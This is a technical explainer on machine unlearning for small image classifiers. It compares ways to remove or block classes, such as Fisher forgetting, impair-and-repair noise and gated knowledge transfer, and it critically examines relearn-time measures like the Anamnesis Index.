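# Making small neural classifiers slow to relearn unwanted classes

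## The setting: a classifier, an intervention and a later retraining

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to assign labels from example pictures. Sometimes the owner of a trained network wants to remove a label, perhaps because the pictures behind it were private or because it would let a stranger learn something sensitive from a photograph. Machine unlearning is the field that tries to remove such material from a network without retraining it from scratch. Its methods can usually reduce accuracy on a class to zero. But anyone who has the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can train it further, and a little training often brings the class back. Some researchers therefore pursue the harder goal of making a network slow to relearn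 the class.

The unwanted classes are those that the network should not recognise and should be slow to learn; papers call them forget, restricted, malicious or harmful classes. The wanted classes are those on which it must stay accurate. An intervention is whatever the owner does to the network before release to remove the unwanted classes or keep them out. Retraining is any later training that could teach the network to recognise them, whether or not the training data includes pictures of them.

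### A small image classifier

The network has two parts. The feature extractor, written $\phi$, is a stack of layers that turns an image $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, whose entries are the image's features. The head is the last layer, and it turns that vector into one score per class. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, write the score of class $k$ as

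$$z_k(x) = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and $b_k$ is a single number, the bias. Each class therefore has its own row in the head: a list of weights and a bias. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the true label $y$ for picture $x$. The loss is near zero when this probability is near one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Each gradient step changes every weight and bias $\theta$ slightly to reduce the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$, where the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training pictures.

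The gradient for the biases equals $p_k - 1$ for the true class and $p_k$ for every other class, so each step raises the bias of the true class and lowers all the others. A class missing from the training pictures is never the true class, so every step lowers its bias and the network ends up not predicting it. Optimisers and weight decay alter the exact path, as Zheng, Chen and colleagues note, but the tendency remains.

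Three image datasets come up often. MNIST holds grey-scale images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, which makes it much harder. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reports that one baseline network reached 99.5% test accuracy on MNIST, 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and 63.4% on CIFAR-100. The ResNet-18 (a standard eighteen-layer network) that Zheng, Chen and colleagues use does better, with accuracy of about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on CIFAR-100.

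### Hiding a class without removing it

Suppose the owner of a digit classifier has to remove the digit 9. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) opens with this case. The owner deletes the row for 9 from the head, so the network returns nine scores instead of ten. Accuracy on nines falls to zero because no picture can receive that label, but the feature extractor is unchanged. If the old network could tell nines from other digits, its features still separate them, and the deleted row is one example of a row that can use those features to recognize nines. Restoring the class requires finding one list of weights and one bias. *NOVO* (2025), a paper on vision transformers built for unlearning, likewise notes that masking a class's score leaves the features unchanged.

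Zheng, Chen and colleagues made an even smaller change, subtracting 15 from the bias of only one class in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. This divides the odds of that class against any other by $e^{15}$, or about three million. Accuracy on the class fell from 93.2% to 0%. Accuracy on the other nine rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the network no longer misclassified their images as the hidden class. By the usual scores (accuracy on unwanted classes, accuracy on wanted ones, time spent) this is a near-perfect result, but adding 15 back to the bias undoes it. The researchers offer it as a diagnostic, not as a method anyone should use.

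Even serious unlearning methods can leave a class easy to recover. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested several methods with a linear probe, which freezes the feature extractor, trains a new head on pictures of all the classes, and measures its accuracy. One of the methods, Random-label, trains the network on the unwanted pictures with random labels attached. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, it reduced accuracy on that class to 0%, but accuracy under the probe was 92.5%, compared with 94.0% for the untouched network. When they locked the feature extractor so that only the head could change, the methods still reduced accuracy on the unwanted class to zero or close to it in most settings.

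A high probe score doesn't prove that a network retains knowledge of the removed class, however. Gao and colleagues trained a network from scratch on only the other nine classes, and the probe still reached 77.4% on the tenth. Features that distinguish nine kinds of object are mostly good enough to distinguish one more. An owner might therefore have either of two separate goals, and the difference matters.

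### Removal and prevention

In removal, the network already recognises the class, and the owner wants it to be as if it had never learned to. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), compares the altered network with a reference model, which is a network of the same design trained from scratch on the original training set without the data to be forgotten. Removal succeeds when nobody can tell the two networks apart. Because training involves chance (random initial weights, random order of pictures), Golatkar and colleagues state the condition for distributions of weights instead of single networks. If the altered and reference networks have the same distribution of weights, any quantity an attacker might compute from the weights also has the same distribution for both.

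In prevention, the owner wants the class to be harder for the network to learn than it would be for one that had never seen it. The network may not recognise the class to begin with. In *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes*, Zheng, Yang and Yeh (2024) distinguish their goal, the "prevention of learning", from the "removal of" classes in machine unlearning. They look for starting weights from which training goes badly on the unwanted classes and normally on the others.

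Removal and prevention conflict if both are defined strictly. An attacker can compute from a network's weights how long it needs to learn a class, so after perfect removal that time must match the reference model's. The probe result above suggests that the reference model would not be very slow to learn the class. A network that takes longer than the reference model has succeeded at prevention, but the extra time distinguishes it from the model that removal was supposed to imitate. Fast relearning therefore does not by itself show that a removal method failed, and it needs to be compared with the reference model's learning time.

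### Slow compared with what?

The usual measure is relearn time, the number of training steps or epochs an altered network needs to reach a set loss or accuracy on the unwanted classes. Relearn time means little unless it is compared with that of another network, and there are three natural candidates for the comparison.

The easiest network to compare against is the original, before the intervention. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) use this comparison in *SOPHON*, a prevention method, where a protected network should still do badly on the restricted task after retraining that would have made the original network good at it. For removal, the comparison is almost uninformative because the original network already recognises the class and has nothing to relearn.

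The reference model is the right comparison for removal. An altered network that relearns the class much faster than the reference model has kept something of it, while one that relearns more slowly has acquired some resistance to relearning.

Then there is the fresh network, which has the same design and random weights. It stands for the retrainer's option of ignoring the released network altogether. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, turn this into a formula. Let $C(\theta, p)$ be the computing cost of training from weights $\theta$ until performance reaches $p$. What the retrainer gains from the released weights $\tilde\theta$, over random weights $\theta^r$, is

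$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{compute}} = C(\theta^r, p) - C(\tilde\theta, p)$$

and blocking works if the gain is zero or less. They define a matching quantity for data, which fixes the number of samples at $n$ and compares the performance that each starting point reaches. Deng and colleagues grade their own results against the fresh network as well. Training from scratch is the worst that can happen to the retrainer, and anything between that and the original network's performance counts as a partial success for the retrainer.

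For small networks, the most important comparison is with a fresh network, because training one from scratch takes very little time. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained a network of 1.97 million parameters to 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one NVIDIA A100. That time excludes a one-off compilation of several minutes; a run without compilation takes 3.83 seconds. A standard ResNet-18 run takes about five minutes. If an intervention stretches the relearning of one CIFAR-10 class to ten minutes on the same chip, a retrainer who has the full training set will discard the altered network and train a new one in under four seconds. Even if the intervention made relearning a hundred times slower, it would not delay this retrainer.

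The argument depends on the retrainer having plenty of pictures. With only a handful per class, a fresh network does poorly, so an altered network that is no better than a fresh one does hinder the retrainer. Even then, some tasks are too easy to block. Henderson and colleagues wanted to stop a small language model from identifying gender in short biographies, but found that a randomly initialised model could pass 90% accuracy after ten examples. They therefore replaced every pronoun in the texts with "they" or "their" to make the task hard enough for an experiment.

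The retrainer can also keep only some of the released weights. Deng and colleagues list options such as keeping all but the last layer or last few layers and randomly reinitializing the rest. A fair test of slowness should let the retrainer use whichever starting point is quickest.

### Four conditions

Slowness alone is easy to achieve, since a network with ruined weights may be slow to learn anything. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for a defence that cover more than slowness. The paper is about large language models, where the worry is that someone trains away a model's safety behaviour, but the conditions carry over fairly easily to classes.

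Resistance to retraining can be strong or weak, and both forms are defined by a threshold, here the highest accuracy on the unwanted classes that the owner will tolerate. Under strong resistance, accuracy stays below the threshold however long the retraining runs. Under weak resistance, accuracy may pass the threshold, but only after a number of steps that the owner tries to make as large as possible, ideally larger than the retrainer can pay for. For a small classifier, strong resistance can hold only against retraining that begins from the released weights, because a retrainer can instead overwrite them with random numbers and train the network from scratch. Rosati and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, and they list the assumption among the limits of their framework. The assumption fails for a small CIFAR-10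 classifier, which a retrainer can easily afford to train from scratch.

Stability means that the altered network performs about as well on the wanted classes as it did before.

Generalisation means that the intervention also holds against samples it did not use. In-domain generalisation means that the intervention holds when the retrainer uses different pictures of the same unwanted class. This is the least one should expect, since the owner will rarely have the retrainer's pictures. Cross-domain generalisation is more demanding and, for classes, means that an intervention that used pictures of trucks also slows the learning of ships, if ships are unwanted too. A held-out class is an unwanted class that the researchers kept out of the intervention for this test. Rosati and colleagues call it an open question how much cross-domain generalisation one can realistically expect.

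Trainability means that the altered network can still learn new, harmless classes in about as many steps as the unaltered one. They make this condition optional because a network that nobody can train further is still protected. But the condition seems hard to drop when testing on held-out classes. An intervention that slowed the learning of every new class would do very well on a held-out unwanted class, and only training a harmless new class alongside it would show that the effect wasn't specific to unwanted classes.

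They also recommend that the retraining in a test use as many samples and epochs as possible, and learning rates ranging from too low to learn anything to so high that they wreck the network. Resistance at a single learning rate may only mean that the rate was badly chosen.

### Which samples the intervention may use

Methods differ a good deal in what they ask the owner to have on file. There are roughly four levels.

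- All samples: the intervention can draw on ample pictures of both the unwanted and the wanted classes. Most work on prevention sits here. Deng and colleagues assume that the defender can gather samples of the restricted task, Henderson and colleagues assume data that approximates the harmful use, and Zheng, Yang and Yeh train on restricted classes directly.
- A few samples of the unwanted classes: *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (2024) describes an intervention that removes the digit 1 from an MNIST network after tracing which neurons respond to 36 pictures of it. The "zero-shot" in the title is no guide to the access level.
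- Only wanted samples: the owner goes on training with the wanted classes and relies on the falling bias described earlier. This is weaker than it sounds. When Gao and colleagues did it to a whole ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the removed class was still 47.7%; when they let only the head change, it was 0%. Training a reference model needs no more than this level either.
- No samples of any class: deleting a row of the head, or lowering its bias, needs only the weights.

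The level of data access matters in practice because the owner may have good reasons not to hold the pictures. Henderson and colleagues point out that collecting data for a harmful task carries risks, including to the people who label it. The level of access also affects how methods should be compared, since working from the weights alone is much harder than working with thousands of labelled examples. None of the levels limits the retrainer, who may well have every picture the owner lacks. A held-out class is a mixed case, in which the intervention may have used any number of samples from other unwanted classes but none from the class being tested.

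## Relearn time in small convolutional networks

Accuracy on a class cannot show whether a network has lost what it learned about the class or only stopped predicting it. Golatkar and colleagues (2020) therefore retrained networks from which they had tried to remove a class, and counted the epochs until the networks relearned it. They used this test to compare their removal method, which adds noise to the weights, with four simpler ones.

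### Removing a class with noise

The crudest version adds equally strong random noise to every weight. Enough noise makes the altered network indistinguishable from a reference model treated the same way, but it also makes both useless. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which more noise makes the weights more independent of the training data but makes the network perform worse. Golatkar and colleagues wanted to add most of the noise to weights that the wanted classes hardly need.

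Their formula is easiest to follow for a single weight. Let $b$ be the curvature of the loss on the wanted classes, meaning how steeply that loss rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. Let $\sigma_h^2$ be the expected squared difference between the weight in the original network and the same weight in the reference model. Noise with variance $s$ adds about $\frac{1}{2}bs$ to the loss on the wanted classes. It also blurs the difference between the two networks, leaving a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about $\sigma_h^2/2s$. (This divergence measures how easily an observer could tell two distributions apart, and it is zero when they are identical.) The owner wants both quantities small, and so minimizes

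$$\frac{1}{2}bs + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_h^2}{2s}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for better removal. Setting the derivative to zero gives $s = \sqrt{\lambda\sigma_h^2/b}$, so the standard deviation of the noise is $(\lambda\sigma_h^2/b)^{1/4}$. If the curvature for one weight is 10,000 times smaller than for another, that weight gets ten times as much noise.

A real network has too many weights for anyone to compute all the curvatures exactly. Golatkar and colleagues replace them with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix $F$, which holds the average squared gradient of the network's log-probabilities for each weight, measured on the wanted pictures. The altered weights are then

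$$S(w) = w + (\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}F^{-1/4}n$$

with $n$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. In their experiments an exponent of $-1/2$ worked better than $-1/4$, so the noise was even more uneven than the derivation suggests. They call this Fisher forgetting. A second variant, variational forgetting, searches directly for the largest noise that the wanted classes can tolerate.

Golatkar and colleagues used samples of the wanted classes when they ran both variants. They point out that an owner could instead save the curvature matrix at the end of the original training and later subtract the part that comes from the unwanted pictures. The owner would then need only the saved matrix and the unwanted pictures.

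The derivation also assumes that the original network and the reference model have similar weights. Two networks trained separately from random initializations can end up with very different weights, so Golatkar and colleagues first pretrained their networks on a related dataset (CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10). Their reference model learned from CIFAR-100 and then from nine classes of CIFAR-10, so it already has many useful features when relearning starts.

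### The first measurements

The experiments used two small convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across a picture. One was a shortened All-CNN, and the other was a ResNet-18 with half the usual number of filters and no final block. The researchers used CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, a dataset they made from faces of ten celebrities, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They removed either all of class 5 or a hundred of its pictures.

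Each altered network was trained on the full training set, wanted and unwanted classes together, for 50 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The relearn time is the first epoch at which the loss falls below a fixed threshold, whose value the paper does not give.

The table shows the results for All-CNN on CIFAR-10 with the whole class removed. Errors are percentages on training pictures.

| Network | Error on the unwanted class | Error on the wanted classes | Relearn time |
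|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | nothing to relearn |
| Trained further on wanted classes only | 10.0 | 0.0 | short |
| Trained to raise the loss on the unwanted class | 100.0 | 0.0 | short |
| Trained with random labels on the unwanted class | 88.1 | 0.0 | short |
| Class's row in the head removed | 100.0 | 0.0 | short |
| Fisher forgetting | 100.0 | 2.6 | longer, closer to the reference model |
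| Variational forgetting | 100.0 | 2.3 | longer, closer to the reference model |
| Reference model | 100.0 | 0.0 | the time to match |

The last column gives relearn times in words because Golatkar and colleagues plotted them as bars, on an axis running to 35 epochs, and printed no values. The order of the times is therefore more useful than any estimate of the differences between them.

The third row is the most informative. Training to raise the loss on class 5 produced exactly the errors of the reference model, 100% on the unwanted class and 0% on the others, so the removal looked perfect by error alone, yet the network relearned the class quickly. The result for the network trained further on only the wanted classes is less informative, because that network still recognised nine in ten of the unwanted pictures and had little to relearn.

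The two noise methods had longer relearn times, but the noise also did some damage to the wanted classes. Without a timing on a new, harmless class, it is hard to tell how much of the slowness comes from that damage. Golatkar and colleagues also computed an upper bound on the information about class 5 left in the weights. For Fisher forgetting on this network, the bound was about 458,000 nats (a unit of information), or roughly 92 nats for each of the class's 5,000 training pictures. Naming one label out of ten takes only 2.3 nats, so the bound is too loose to show that the information is gone, and much of the argument therefore depends on relearn time.

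Fisher forgetting did badly when others tried it. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) applied it to an All-CNN on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on the wanted classes was only 7.6%, which is worse than guessing. A plausible reason is that the network was not pretrained, since they describe 40 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and mention no earlier dataset. Without pretraining, the original network and the reference model may be too far apart for the noise to cover the difference without a large loss of accuracy.

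### Dividing by the reference model's time

Golatkar and colleagues describe the ideal relearn time in two ways. They call it "ideally slow" in their list of measures, which is the aim of prevention, but elsewhere they want every measure to come close to the reference model's value, which is the aim of removal.

Chundawat and colleagues settled on the second when they introduced the Anamnesis Index, alongside two removal methods that use no training pictures. Let $rt(M, M_{orig}, \alpha)$ be the number of training steps (batches of pictures) that a network $M$ needs to come within $\alpha$ percent of the original network's accuracy on the unwanted classes. With $M_u$ as the altered network and $M_s$ as the reference model, the index is

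$$\text{AIN} = \frac{rt(M_u, M_{orig}, \alpha)}{rt(M_s, M_{orig}, \alpha)}$$

In an invented example, the original network has 90% accuracy on trucks and the margin is 5 percentage points, so the target is 85%. If the altered network reaches 85% after 12 training steps and the reference model after 40, the index is 12/40, or 0.3. An index this low suggests that much of what the altered network had learned about trucks was still in its weights. The original network would score zero because it already meets the target.

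The measure includes a margin because some altered networks regained most of their accuracy within a few steps but took very long to recover the rest. Waiting for full recovery would make such a network look resistant to relearning. Chundawat and colleagues recommend a margin of 5 to 10%, since a very large one pushes all scores towards 1 and a very small one makes them unstable.

The index can differ between networks that have the same accuracy on the removed class. Chundawat and colleagues removed one class from an All-CNN trained on CIFAR-10 and one from another trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits. The same method reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0% in both networks, but the index was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.37 on SVHN. Across their All-CNN experiments, the index ranged from 0.10 to 0.81, so every altered network relearned faster than its reference model.

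For removal, the best score is 1. A score far above 1 is a failure, an example of what Golatkar and colleagues call the Streisand effect, where an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. For prevention, the owner wants a score far above 1. If the altered network in the truck example needed 400 steps, its index would be 10, which is a bad result for removal but possibly a good one for prevention.

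A high score may not be good, because the index leaves out two things that prevention depends on, which are how quickly a fresh network learns the unwanted class and how accurate the treated network remains on the wanted classes. In the truck example, a fresh network might need only 300 steps. One of the highest scores in the paper, 212, belongs to a ResNet9 (a small relative of ResNet-18) whose accuracy on the wanted classes had fallen from 84.8% to 56.8%.

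The 212 also points to a problem with how the index is calculated. Chundawat and colleagues call some of their scores for ResNet9 and LeNet, an early and very small convolutional network, anomalous, and explain that the reference model had reached the target in a single epoch. All twelve scores they report for these two networks are whole numbers, as one would expect if the denominator was 1. When both times are counted in whole epochs and the reference model needs only one, an altered network that needs any retraining cannot score below 1, so the index cannot detect a class that is still there. After one intervention on LeNet, accuracy on the "removed" MNIST digit was 99.4%, compared with 99.6% before, yet the index was 1, the ideal score.

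### What a relearn time depends on

The two papers define relearn time differently. Golatkar and colleagues measured the time until the loss reached a threshold, at a constant learning rate of 0.01. Chundawat and colleagues measured the time until accuracy came within 5% of the original, using batches of 256 images and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold whenever accuracy stalled for two epochs. Each paper reports a single setting, so neither shows how well its results would hold under other settings. Some effects of changing the settings can be worked out without an experiment.

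The threshold can reverse a result. Take the kind of network that made the margin necessary, which recovers quickly at first and slowly afterwards, and compare it with a reference model that improves steadily. In this invented example the original accuracy is again 90%:

| Margin | Target | Steps, altered network | Steps, reference model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80% | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
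| 5 points | 85% | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 1 point | 89% | 400 | 100 | 4 |

Depending on the margin, the same pair of networks gives a failed removal, a perfect removal or strong resistance to relearning. The margins that give the first two results are both within the recommended range. Plotting accuracy against training steps for both networks would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't give a single number.

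Dividing by the reference model's time reduces the effect of the learning rate when steps are small. Halving the rate then roughly doubles the number of steps both networks need, so the raw relearn time doubles while the index barely changes. The division is less reliable at high rates, because one network may become unstable at a rate that suits the other.

The learning rate can also make a trivial change look like strong resistance to relearning. In the network described earlier, Zheng, Chen and colleagues lowered the bias for one class by 15. The gradient for a bias is never larger than 1, so plain gradient descent on that bias alone needs at least 150 steps to move it back at a learning rate of 0.1, and at least 1,500 at 0.01. Training all the weights together would restore the class sooner, and adding 15 back by hand takes no training steps. Relearn time measures how many steps a particular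 training procedure needs, which is only indirect evidence of what remains in the weights.

Batch size determines how many steps make up an epoch. On CIFAR-10, an epoch takes 196 steps with batches of 256 and 1,563 with batches of 32. A relearn time of "two epochs" could therefore mean about 400 weight updates or about 3,100. Counting steps gives a finer measure, although a step with 256 images takes more computation than one with 32.

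The choice of retraining pictures can invalidate the test. If the retrainer uses only the unwanted class, every step raises that class's bias, and the network can reach the target by giving every picture that class's label. Its accuracy on the unwanted class is then high even though it can't tell the classes apart. Golatkar and colleagues avoid this by retraining on all the classes. If there are very few pictures of the unwanted class, the network may memorize them and reach a low training loss without recognizing new ones. A threshold on test accuracy would catch this, but some networks might never reach it, so they would have no finite relearn time.

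The index can also be zero when the retrainer trains only the head. In the linear-probe experiment by Gao, Unal and colleagues, a new head passed 90% accuracy on the removed class for the network trained with random labels, but stayed below 80% for the reference model. With a target of 89%, the altered network reaches it and the reference model never does, so the index is zero. If every layer can change, the reference model can learn new features and will probably reach the target too, which would give the altered network an index above zero.

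### What papers measure now

Another practical drawback of the index is that its denominator requires a reference model, which unlearning methods are usually meant to avoid training. Training one is feasible for small networks, and many researchers already do so, but often for simpler comparisons.

The primary measure in *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) is the absolute difference in accuracy on the removed data between the altered network and the reference model. The paper also reports accuracy on the wanted data and the test set, the success of a membership-inference attack (a program that guesses whether a given picture was in the training set) and unlearning time. Unlearning time is how long the intervention itself takes, not relearn time, and Li and colleagues would class it under efficiency. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) also reports accuracies, membership inference and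 an average gap to the reference model.

An accuracy gap works better for scattered pictures than for whole classes. When *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* removed 1% of the data, the reference model still classified 94.2% of the removed pictures correctly, against 100% for the untouched network, so an altered network's accuracy could be too high or too low. For a whole class, the reference model's accuracy is 0%, and any method that suppresses the label matches it. Membership inference does not reliably solve this problem. Chundawat and colleagues found that their attack gave one altered network a probability of 1 for every group of pictures, including test pictures the network had never trained on, and *Learning with Unlearning* cautions that a chance-level result does not by itself prove successful removal.

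Other work from 2026 tests recovery directly. Gao, Unal and colleagues use the linear probe, and *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports both a Relearning Score and probe accuracy.

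## Removing a class with few or no samples of it

An owner who has to remove a class may no longer have any pictures of it. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) considers a company that must delete a customer's photographs at once, and must then remove the customer's face from a recognition network without using them. In this setting, which the paper calls zero-glance, the intervention may use pictures of the wanted classes but none of the unwanted one. To change the weights that recognise the unwanted class, the method uses artificial images that the network scores as very unlikely to belong to it.

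### Impair and repair

The method, which Tarun and colleagues call UNSIR, starts with images of random noise. The weights stay fixed while gradient steps adjust the pixels of each noise image $N$ to minimize

$$-L(f(N), y) + \lambda \lVert N \rVert$$

where $f$ is the network, $y$ the unwanted class and $L$ the cross-entropy loss. Because of the minus sign, the steps make the loss for class $y$ as large as possible, and the network ends up giving $N$ almost no chance of belonging to $y$. The second term keeps the pixel values small. Without it, the network would later learn to connect the class with large pixel values.

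In the impair step, the owner labels the noise images with the unwanted class, mixes them with real pictures of the wanted classes and trains the network for one epoch at a high learning rate. The network had given that label almost no probability on the noise images, so the gradients are large and the weights change quickly. The network learns to associate the label with the noise instead of with real pictures of the unwanted class. This also lowers accuracy on the wanted classes, so the repair step trains the network for one more epoch on wanted pictures alone.

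For CIFAR-10, the researchers used 1,000 pictures of each wanted class, a fifth of those available. The whole intervention took under four seconds, compared with 617 seconds for training the reference model. After repair, a ResNet-18's accuracy on the wanted classes was 34.8% with 50 pictures per class and 74.0% with 3,000, compared with 77.9% originally.

The table gives their results for removing one class from CIFAR-10. Accuracies are percentages and relearn times are in epochs.

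| Network | ResNet-18: unwanted | wanted | relearn time | All-CNN: unwanted | wanted | relearn time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0 | 77.9 | – | 91.0 | 82.6 | – |
| Trained further on wanted classes | 24.6 | 78.1 | 8 | 31.1 | 85.0 | 12 |
| Trained to raise the loss on the unwanted class | 7.4 | 66.7 | 54 | 13.5 | 42.4 | 18 |
| Impair and repair | 0 | 71.1 | 90 | 0 | 73.9 | over 100 |
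| Reference model | 0 | 78.3 | 77 | 0 | 85.9 | over 100 |

Relearn time here is the number of epochs until accuracy on the unwanted class returns to its original value, with no margin. The altered ResNet-18 took slightly longer than the reference model, which is a good result for removal but very little protection against relearning. Each epoch in this test uses only 500 random training pictures, so 90 epochs use 45,000 pictures, less than one ordinary pass through CIFAR-10.

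The result of this comparison also varies. When Tarun and colleagues removed two classes from All-CNN, the altered network relearned them in 74 epochs, while the reference model needed more than 100. On ResNet-18, lowering $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the relearn time from 90 epochs to over 100, although accuracy on both groups hardly changed. A gap of 13 epochs between two networks is probably too small to mean much.

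Some of the removal happens in the repair step, which uses no noise. With a lower learning rate of 0.001 in the impair step, the ResNet-18 still recognised 72.1% of the unwanted pictures after that step. One epoch of repair on the wanted classes then cut this to 0.8%. In All-CNN the figure fell from 77.0% to 3.4%. Part of that drop may come from the falling bias of the missing class, which is easy to reverse. The paper gives no relearn times for these settings.

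The altered ResNet-18 also ended up about twice as far from the original weights as the reference model did (a distance of 164 against 82). Tarun and colleagues argue that closeness to the reference model isn't necessary, because many different sets of weights can count as having forgotten a class. This standard is looser than Golatkar and colleagues' standard.

Results on harder tasks were mixed. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 lost one class completely, but its accuracy on the rest fell from 78.7% to 75.4%. A vision transformer trained to recognise a hundred faces still identified 26% of the pictures of twenty people the method was supposed to remove.

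### Working without any original pictures

Chundawat and colleagues, including the same researchers, then did without pictures of the wanted classes as well, which they call zero-shot unlearning. Their simpler method again makes noise images that raise the loss on the unwanted class. For each wanted class, it also makes noise images that lower the loss, to replace the missing real pictures. It then trains the network on both kinds. They left out a repair step because running it on the artificial images did not restore accuracy.

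Their other method, gated knowledge transfer, builds a new network. The original network acts as a teacher. The student has the same design but starts from random weights, and a third network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. If the teacher gives an image the probability $t_i$ for class $i$ and the student gives it $s_i$, their disagreement is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$\sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

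The generator takes one step to increase this disagreement, and the student then takes ten steps to reduce it. This trains the generator to keep producing images on which the student does not yet match the teacher. The student's intermediate layers are also trained to respond most strongly to the same parts of an image as the teacher's.

The gate is a filter between the generator and the student. An image passes only if $t_i < \epsilon$ for every unwanted class $i$, and Chundawat and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. A network with no information about an image would give each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so the threshold can be no higher than that. At 0.5, training was unstable and never came close to the target accuracies. At 0.1, the generator eventually stopped producing images that passed.

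The next table gives both methods' results for removing one class from an All-CNN. The index is the Anamnesis Index, which is the unlearned model's relearn time divided by the reference model's.

| Dataset | Wanted, original | Noise: unwanted | wanted | index | Gated transfer: unwanted | wanted | index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.1 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 0.11 | 0 | 82.0 | 0.81 |
| SVHN | 94.5 | 42.3 | 72.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 92.4 | 0.37 |
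| MNIST | 97.8 | 0 | 10.6 | 0.31 | 0 | 97.1 | 0.65 |

The noise method performed badly on every measure. On CIFAR-10 it destroyed most of the accuracy on the wanted classes, yet the network relearned the removed class about nine times as fast as the reference model. So damaging a network doesn't necessarily make it slow to relearn. The damage probably occurred because an image can get a high score for "cat" without looking like a cat, and training on such images teaches the network little about real ones.

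Gated transfer kept most of the accuracy on wanted classes in these networks, but the loss varied with the class removed. Chundawat and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn. The student's accuracy on the wanted classes was 0.1 points below a reference model's when they removed class 4 (deer), but more than 10 points below when they removed class 3 (cats) or class 5 (dogs). They attribute the difference to how much the network's representation of a class overlaps with those of other classes. That would fit cats and dogs, since a filter that rejects anything resembling a dog probably also rejects images that could have helped the student learn to recognize cats.

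The filter also fails to block all information about the removed class. With All-CNN on MNIST, the student's accuracy on the removed digit stayed at zero for about 250 epochs and then rose sharply, even though the student had never received an image that the teacher gave a 1% or higher probability of being that digit. Chundawat and colleagues explain that once the student has learned the wanted classes, most of its remaining disagreement with the teacher concerns the unwanted one, so the generator's images shift towards that class. The teacher's small probabilities may still carry information, since an image given a 0.9% probability of being a zero is likely to look more like a zero than one given 0.001%. The teacher's intermediate layers, which the student copies, may carry information too. This might also be why the index stays below 1 even when accuracy is zero.

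The owner therefore has to stop training in time. Chundawat and colleagues reported the student with the highest accuracy on the wanted classes among those that scored 0% on the unwanted one, measuring both on real pictures. So although the method changed the weights without any original pictures, the published figures depended on having some. The researchers suggest substituting synthetic pictures from DeepInversion, a technique that reconstructs training-like images from a network. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, accuracy on the synthetic unwanted pictures began to rise at nearly the same epoch as accuracy on real ones.

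### A few pictures of every class

Many owners will still have a few pictures. Singh, Mazumder and Karim (2022), in *Attaining Class-level Forgetting in Pretrained Model using Few Samples*, assume a few labelled pictures of both the wanted and the unwanted classes. In their main experiment, they used 50 pictures per class, a tenth of the training set, to remove twenty classes from networks trained on CIFAR-100.

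Their method first looks for the weights that matter most to the unwanted classes. It turns the unwanted pictures grey, so they differ slightly from the colour pictures the network was trained on, and computes the gradient for every weight. In each layer it selects the weights with the largest gradients, enough that setting them to zero would ruin accuracy on those classes. It doesn't leave them at zero, because the wanted classes use many of the same weights.

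Instead it trains only the selected weights, for ten epochs, to minimize

$$\frac{1}{S}\Big(\sum_{\text{wanted}} \ell \;-\; \sum_{\text{unwanted}} \ell\Big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{kd}$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss on one picture and $S$ is the number of pictures in the batch. The minus sign raises the loss on the unwanted pictures. The last term, a distillation loss, penalizes any change in the scores that the network gives the wanted classes, and it applies to pictures from both groups. It is essential. Without it, accuracy on the wanted classes in a ResNet-56 fell from 69.9% to 6.5%, and with it to 69.3%. Accuracy on the unwanted classes went from 70.8% to zero. Fine-tuning on the few wanted pictures alone had left it at 66.9%.

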